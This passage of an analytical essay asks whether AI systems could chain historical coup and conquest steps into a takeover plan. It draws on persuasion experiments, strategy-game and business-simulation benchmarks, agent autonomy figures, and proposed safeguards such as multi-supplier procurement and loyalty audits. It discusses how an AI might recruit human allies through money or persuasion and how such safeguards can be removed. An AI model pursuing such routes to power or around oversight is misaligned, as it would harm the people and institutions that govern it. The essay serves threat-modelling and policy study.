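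The Company is a good precedent for a firm that gradually acquires public functions while formally remaining subordinate to someone else. But it won those functions with an army, which AI companies don't have. AI companies have real power over users who can't take their data elsewhere, but they can't collect taxes. Stanger's comparison also concerns companies run by people, so it isn't evidence about whether an AI could take control from them.

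DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* compares the chip maker Nvidia with Germany by size, putting Nvidia's value at over $5 trillion, about as much as Germany produces in a year. A company's market value reflects all the profits investors expect it to make in future, so it isn't the same kind of measure as one year's output, and neither figure shows whether a company can make anyone obey it.

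According to Common Dreams, about 40 per cent of members of Parliament owned shares in the East India Company. Parliament nevertheless put it under a government board in 1784, ended its trade in the 1830s and handed its territories to the Crown in 1858. So a legislature with a financial interest in a company can still bring it under control, though it took Parliament a century after Plassey. For Indians, this mostly meant a change of rulers. Davidson and colleagues have a similar worry about AI. They advise governments to avoid merging AI development into one state project unless other dangers make it necessary, because the project's leader could misuse it.

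### The practical obstacles

Sceptics object that takeover stories leave out difficult steps. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden takeover usually don't explain how it would physically lead to catastrophe. New weapons need factories, materials, skilled workers and years of testing, however clever their designer is. Governments can freeze bank accounts. An AI that communicates through text and video may find it hard to inspire the loyalty that great conquerors did.

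Cortés lacked food, knowledge of the country and enough men, and his allies supplied all three. In Tehran the CIA relied on the Rashidians' contacts. These allies didn't have to be loyal. Tlaxcala wanted to defeat the Aztecs, Mir Jafar wanted the throne of Bengal, and each cooperated for as long as it suited them. An AI that could offer money or useful advice might make similar bargains without inspiring anyone.

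Allies can only provide what they already have, though. Tlaxcala could supply warriors, but not a weapon that nobody had ever tested. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself expects progress to speed up least in fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. So the objection is stronger against scenarios that depend on a new technology than against those that depend on money and persuasion.

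The reply also raises a problem. An AI that depends on human allies faces the same dangers as human plotters. Iranian and Syrian officers, for example, revealed the CIA's plans. An AI that does without people avoids those dangers but needs robots and automated factories on a scale that doesn't exist yet. If a scenario has the AI rely on people for physical work but act without them when it needs secrecy, it should explain how the AI gets from one to the other.

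### Defences against old and new steps

Defences already exist against some familiar steps. Banks check for stolen money, and counter-intelligence services look for officials who have taken bribes. After Porsche's bid, Germany required investors to disclose hidden stakes. These defences often fail, but an AI or its human helpers would still have to get past them.

Davidson and colleagues adapt old defences to AI in several of their proposals. They want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single person can command enough of it for a coup. Rulers who feared their generals have long divided their armies for the same reason. They also propose that companies record how their staff use powerful models and require several people to approve dangerous work, and that auditors search models for secret loyalties.

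Other proposals would have AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, as reluctant human soldiers sometimes do. But usurpers nearly always claim to be acting lawfully, and such claims were the most common step in the historical cases. Davidson and colleagues warn that an AI trained to follow the letter of the law might accept a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. Letting a committee settle doubtful cases is also risky, because AI that always deferred to the committee would let its members stage a coup.

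Restricting access to a model that is good at hacking keeps it away from criminals, but it also concentrates that ability among fewer people. Anthropic restricted a model this way in April 2026, as Stanger recounts, when it withheld its most capable model from the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. As a compromise, Davidson and colleagues suggest giving legislators, auditors and other independent groups the same access as the company's leaders, or at least letting them see how those leaders use the model.

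Any such defence is weak if the people it constrains can disable it. Stanger cites Facebook, which set up an independent board in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, though they think one person could not remove others, such as government oversight.

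South Korea's assembly had time to stop Yoon because soldiers held back. If the troops had never hesitated, its members might not have reached the chamber. Limits on who can command troops that never hesitate would therefore have to be in place before anyone deploys them.

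## Whether language models can assemble known steps into a working plan

Davidson and colleagues assume an AI that plans better than the best human experts, so their scenarios can't tell us whether a language model could put a plan together in the first place. To carry out a chain of familiar steps, a model would need four things:

1. a record of the steps that people have taken before;
2. enough skill to carry out each of them;
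3. a way of choosing steps and putting them in order;
4. the ability to notice when a step has failed and do something else.

The historical cases are mostly evidence about the record. For the rest there are experiments on models, many of them from 2026.

### What a model can learn from reading

Nearly every decisive step in the six cases has a written precedent, so a model has probably read about most of them. But reading about the steps doesn't give it practice in carrying them out. Pizarro may have benefited from the literate tradition that Diamond credits, but he had also captured local rulers himself before he reached Cajamarca. A reader can learn from an account of the ambush where the horsemen hid, but won't gain Pizarro's sense of when to attack or wait.

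The record is also slanted towards successes and the winners' versions of them. Most retellings of the fall of Tenochtitlan go back to Cortés's letters, and Restall published his case against them nearly five centuries later. A model that weighted each version by its popularity would overrate the value of capturing a ruler. Its training data could also include Restall's critique and reviews arguing that he goes too far, which would give it more evidence than any conquistador had. It is unclear whether the model would give a good correction more weight than a popular story. Lifchits and colleagues' betting experiment showed that people often don't.

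### Skill at persuasion

Persuasion is a useful skill to test because Clive, Roosevelt and Chun all needed other people to change sides. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again.

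The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a nonpolitical topic, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

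The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It produced almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

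The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These are large effects, but the conversations had little in common with recruiting Mir Jafar. He risked his life over several weeks and had to trust the English to keep their side of the bargain, while the participants risked at most £1 and didn't know their persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the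 human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading would matter a great deal in a slow campaign to win public trust, but much less in persuading an officer who has to choose a side once, on the night of a coup.

### Strategy in Diplomacy and Civilization

Researchers often use long games to test whether a model can choose and order moves. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers and negotiate alliances that nothing enforces, so they face some of the same problems as people at the court of Bengal. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero finished in the top tenth of the players in an anonymous online league. Its language model wrote its messages to other players, while a separate planning program, trained partly by playing against itself, chose the moves.

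Meta's other Diplomacy program, Diplodocus, had no language model and played a version of the game without talking. Professional players quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) said it repeatedly used strategies that experienced players avoid. It often gave up areas that people would consider vital in order to push into others that were easier to defend. One player suspected that experts, himself included, would get better results on average by copying how it handled alliances. So a machine can find good strategies that aren't in its human examples. But Diplodocus found them by playing against itself, which works because Diplomacy has fixed rules and a final score. The forum reader objected that a takeover has no fixed rules or final score.

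General-purpose language models have usually had no such training in the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports tests in which each model played France in 20 games, with negotiation, against the same opponents. Larger models scored higher on average. OpenAI's o3 usually built a large army while keeping good relations with the other players, a combination that would also help a conspirator. But the models had error rates of 6 to 14 per cent, and their opponents were also models. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) compares models with people in another conquest game with negotiation. The people made simpler deals than the models did, and got more promises of support than they gave.

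Civilization VI is a harder test of long planning, because a player has to run an economy, research, diplomacy and an army, sometimes for 300 turns or more. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) had models from four families play 23 full games against the game's built-in opponents. The models won three, all at a difficulty level that experienced human players usually beat, though the experiment had no human players for comparison.

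Many people have written strategy guides for this game, and the models also received a playbook of more than 200 lines. They very probably knew what they ought to do. Andrews and colleagues therefore measured whether the models did what they had just said they would do. They took concrete commitments from the models' own planning notes, such as founding a second city, and checked the next ten turns:

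score = (commitments carried out + ½ × commitments partly carried out) / all commitments

The scores of the three model families with enough data ranged from 48 to 66 per cent. Slowness explains only part of the shortfall, because the score across all the models rose from 41 per cent after five turns to 58 per cent after ten, but then only to 63 per cent after twenty. Some of the abandoned commitments may have been sensible changes of plan, which this measure can't distinguish from forgetting. The sample was small, at 142 commitments from 13 games, and the models dated from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

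Organizing the same kind of model better can improve its results. *SAGA* (2026) describes a system that plays a similar game. One planner gives separate instructions to six specialists, in areas such as diplomacy and the military, and draws lessons from each finished game for the next. Its fifth game was consistently better than its first on all four maps. A plotter can sometimes learn from an earlier attempt too, as Chun did from watching Park. But a plotter's opponents can also learn, as Castro and his army did from Guatemala, while the computer opponents in a strategy game don't learn from earlier matches.

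### Running a simulated business

Running a business is closer to the forum reader's own example of a real-world trial. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five models 20 simulated vending machines, 40,000 yuan and 180 days. The models had to choose among 1,372 products, set prices, order stock three days ahead and pay for every visit to a machine. The simulation drew on sales records from a real vending company. For comparison, a program with no language model followed textbook rules for managing stock.

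| Who ran the machines | Average final assets (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Rule-following program | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

Every model made money in all three of its attempts, so all of them could assemble the basic steps of the business into a working plan. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the simple program, which followed a short list of rules, and it did so every time, with over 50% more profit. Judging language models by the other four would therefore underestimate the best one. But the experiment covers a single simulated market, and its human benchmark is indirect, because people wrote the program's rules but didn't play themselves.

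The simulation also had no competitors trying to ruin the business. Other experiments have opponents, but those are usually machines too. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which the tested model runs one roasting firm and negotiates with five other firms, all run by a single fixed model. Doing well against that model would be weak evidence about how a plan would fare against a frightened government.

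### Combining facts learned separately

Games and businesses test many abilities at once. Assembling a chain from the historical record would require a narrower one, combining two things learned in different places. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans tested this in 2024. They trained models on one document saying who a made-up person had married and another saying where the spouse was born, then asked where the person's spouse was born. Models did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, but could connect the two facts when they could write out their reasoning first.

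This test covered facts, and combining skills may be harder. Still, models now routinely reason in writing before they answer, so the scattering of takeover steps over many books is probably not much of an obstacle in itself, though working out which steps fit the situation is harder.

### Noticing that a step has failed

The chance to retry a step helps only someone who notices the failure and changes something. Roosevelt could save the coup in Tehran because he knew within hours that the arrest of Mossadeq had failed.

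The models playing Civilization could check at any time whether a rival was about to win. The playbook advised them to do so every 20 turns, but they did it only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of their 20 defeats, the warning was available for at least the last 20 turns and the model never checked for it. More checking might not have saved those games. Andrews and colleagues point out that a human player sees much of this information on the screen without trying, whereas a model receives only what it requests. A conspirator who depended on informants would face the same problem. Clive was writing for news of Mir Jafar until the last days before Plassey.

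Models can also fix a mistake and then make it again. In one of Shi and colleagues' runs, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three. The system rejected the orders, and the model sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four impossible orders and fixed them in the same way. The model seems to have followed a learned habit and corrected the result each time. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on, even though the model had months of sales figures by then. Changing conditions may explain some of the slowdown.

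### How long models can work without help

OpenAI has published figures for real work in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its own researchers use AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a computer's command line. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents finished research tasks with no human intervention:

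| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates at least doubled in seven months, though OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed the tasks they gave the agents. If a longer task consisted of two shorter ones with independent chances of success, an agent in October would have finished both with probability 0.46², or about 21 per cent. The actual rate was 35 per cent. Agents may have recovered from some of their mistakes, or researchers may have trusted them with long tasks only where they were already reliable. The second explanation has some support, because success depended heavily on the kind of work. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

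A working day is still short compared with the ten weeks of the plot in Bengal. These rates also understate how much people help. In figures covering earlier months of 2026, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A human plotter using the model could provide that help, but a model plotting against everyone would have to do without it.

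### Proofs and political plans

The strongest evidence that models can produce something new comes from mathematics. An AI showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down by constructing an example in which they do, and nobody had written one down before. Even if all the pieces were familiar, as Ruthenis thinks, a system that could only repeat what it had read would not have found that example.

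But a formal proof is unusually easy to check. A computer program can go through it line by line and accept or reject it, so an AI can quickly discard thousands of failed attempts. No program can check a conspiracy this way, and a failed attempt warns the victim. The no-precedent claim started from this distinction between games with a quick test of success and goals without one. The proofs therefore show that a model doesn't need an example of the finished result, but not that it can manage without a great many quick, low-risk trials.

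The distinction is less sharp for single steps than for a whole plan. Researchers can measure a participant's change of opinion after 14 minutes, and they can check whether money has arrived in an account. Developers could train a model by trial and error on steps like these, even if nobody could train it on seizures of power. Such a model could still make de Soto's mistake of using well-practised steps in the wrong place.

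### Whether the search includes takeover plans

A model with all of these abilities would still have to include a takeover among the plans it considers, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes one of the conditions for an AI to seek power deliberately. Someone going out for coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to be sure of getting it, and would dismiss the idea if it came up. Carlsmith contrasts this with overlooking a plan that would suit the person, as when someone with no conscience never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour.

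A model is unlikely to miss the idea of a takeover through an oversight of this sort, because the record contains the history of conquest, decades of fiction, and detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027*. It might still lack a good version of the idea. Carlsmith suggests that developers might one day be able to edit or filter the plans that an AI considers. That would protect people from an AI acting on its own initiative, but it would do less about a general or company head who asked for such a plan directly, unless the filter also covered requests.

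In Carlsmith's account, an AI must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, which the models playing Civilization did not reliably do. He points out that the classic arguments for expecting AI takeover assume an AI so powerful that it could succeed easily and in many ways. If success is doubtful, an AI has to compare a risky attempt with what it could get peacefully, and it may well prefer the peaceful option. So an AI has a reason not to try if it knows it can't put together a good plan, but not if it overrates its plan, as the CIA's leaders overrated theirs before the Bay of Pigs.

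### Byrnes's case against language models

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, doubts that language models will ever be able to assemble known steps into a working plan. His example is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. When he wrote, models could do only parts of this. If people were like language models, he says, we would need angels to keep stepping in to assign us tasks and keep the project on track. He doesn't expect more training or better tools to change this, because he thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. He cites the human brain as evidence that a better kind exists. With a single brain design, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah.

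Byrnes still thinks AI is dangerous, but he expects the danger to come from a better algorithm that someone will discover, not from language models. After that discovery, he thinks it might take 30 person-years of research or less to get from a system that barely impresses anyone to superintelligence.

Byrnes answers several objections. One is that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. He replies that simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, can take a long time to find, and that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was still unproved despite a $1 million prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, but the problem had been open for more than 160 years, so the example still supports his point. However, the proof weakens his answer to people who expect language models to discover the new algorithm themselves. He predicted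 that they would be helpful research tools like Google or a software library, and it is hard to describe the AI systems behind the 2026 proofs that way.

Others object that language models will reach superintelligence first. Byrnes disagrees but says he won't argue the point, so his main claim about language models is a forecast. The evidence since then is mixed. GPT-6.1 Sol beat a sound set of rules at running a small business for six simulated months, and OpenAI's agents finish far more of their tasks alone than they did in March. However, a vending business with 309,000 yuan in assets is far smaller than a billion-dollar company, and the agents still need people to step in.

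The billion-dollar company is a reasonable test for an AI that has to take over without human help, but it is too demanding for a plot in which people do some of the work. A human plotter could play the role of Byrnes's angels by choosing the language model's next task and noticing when the last one had failed.
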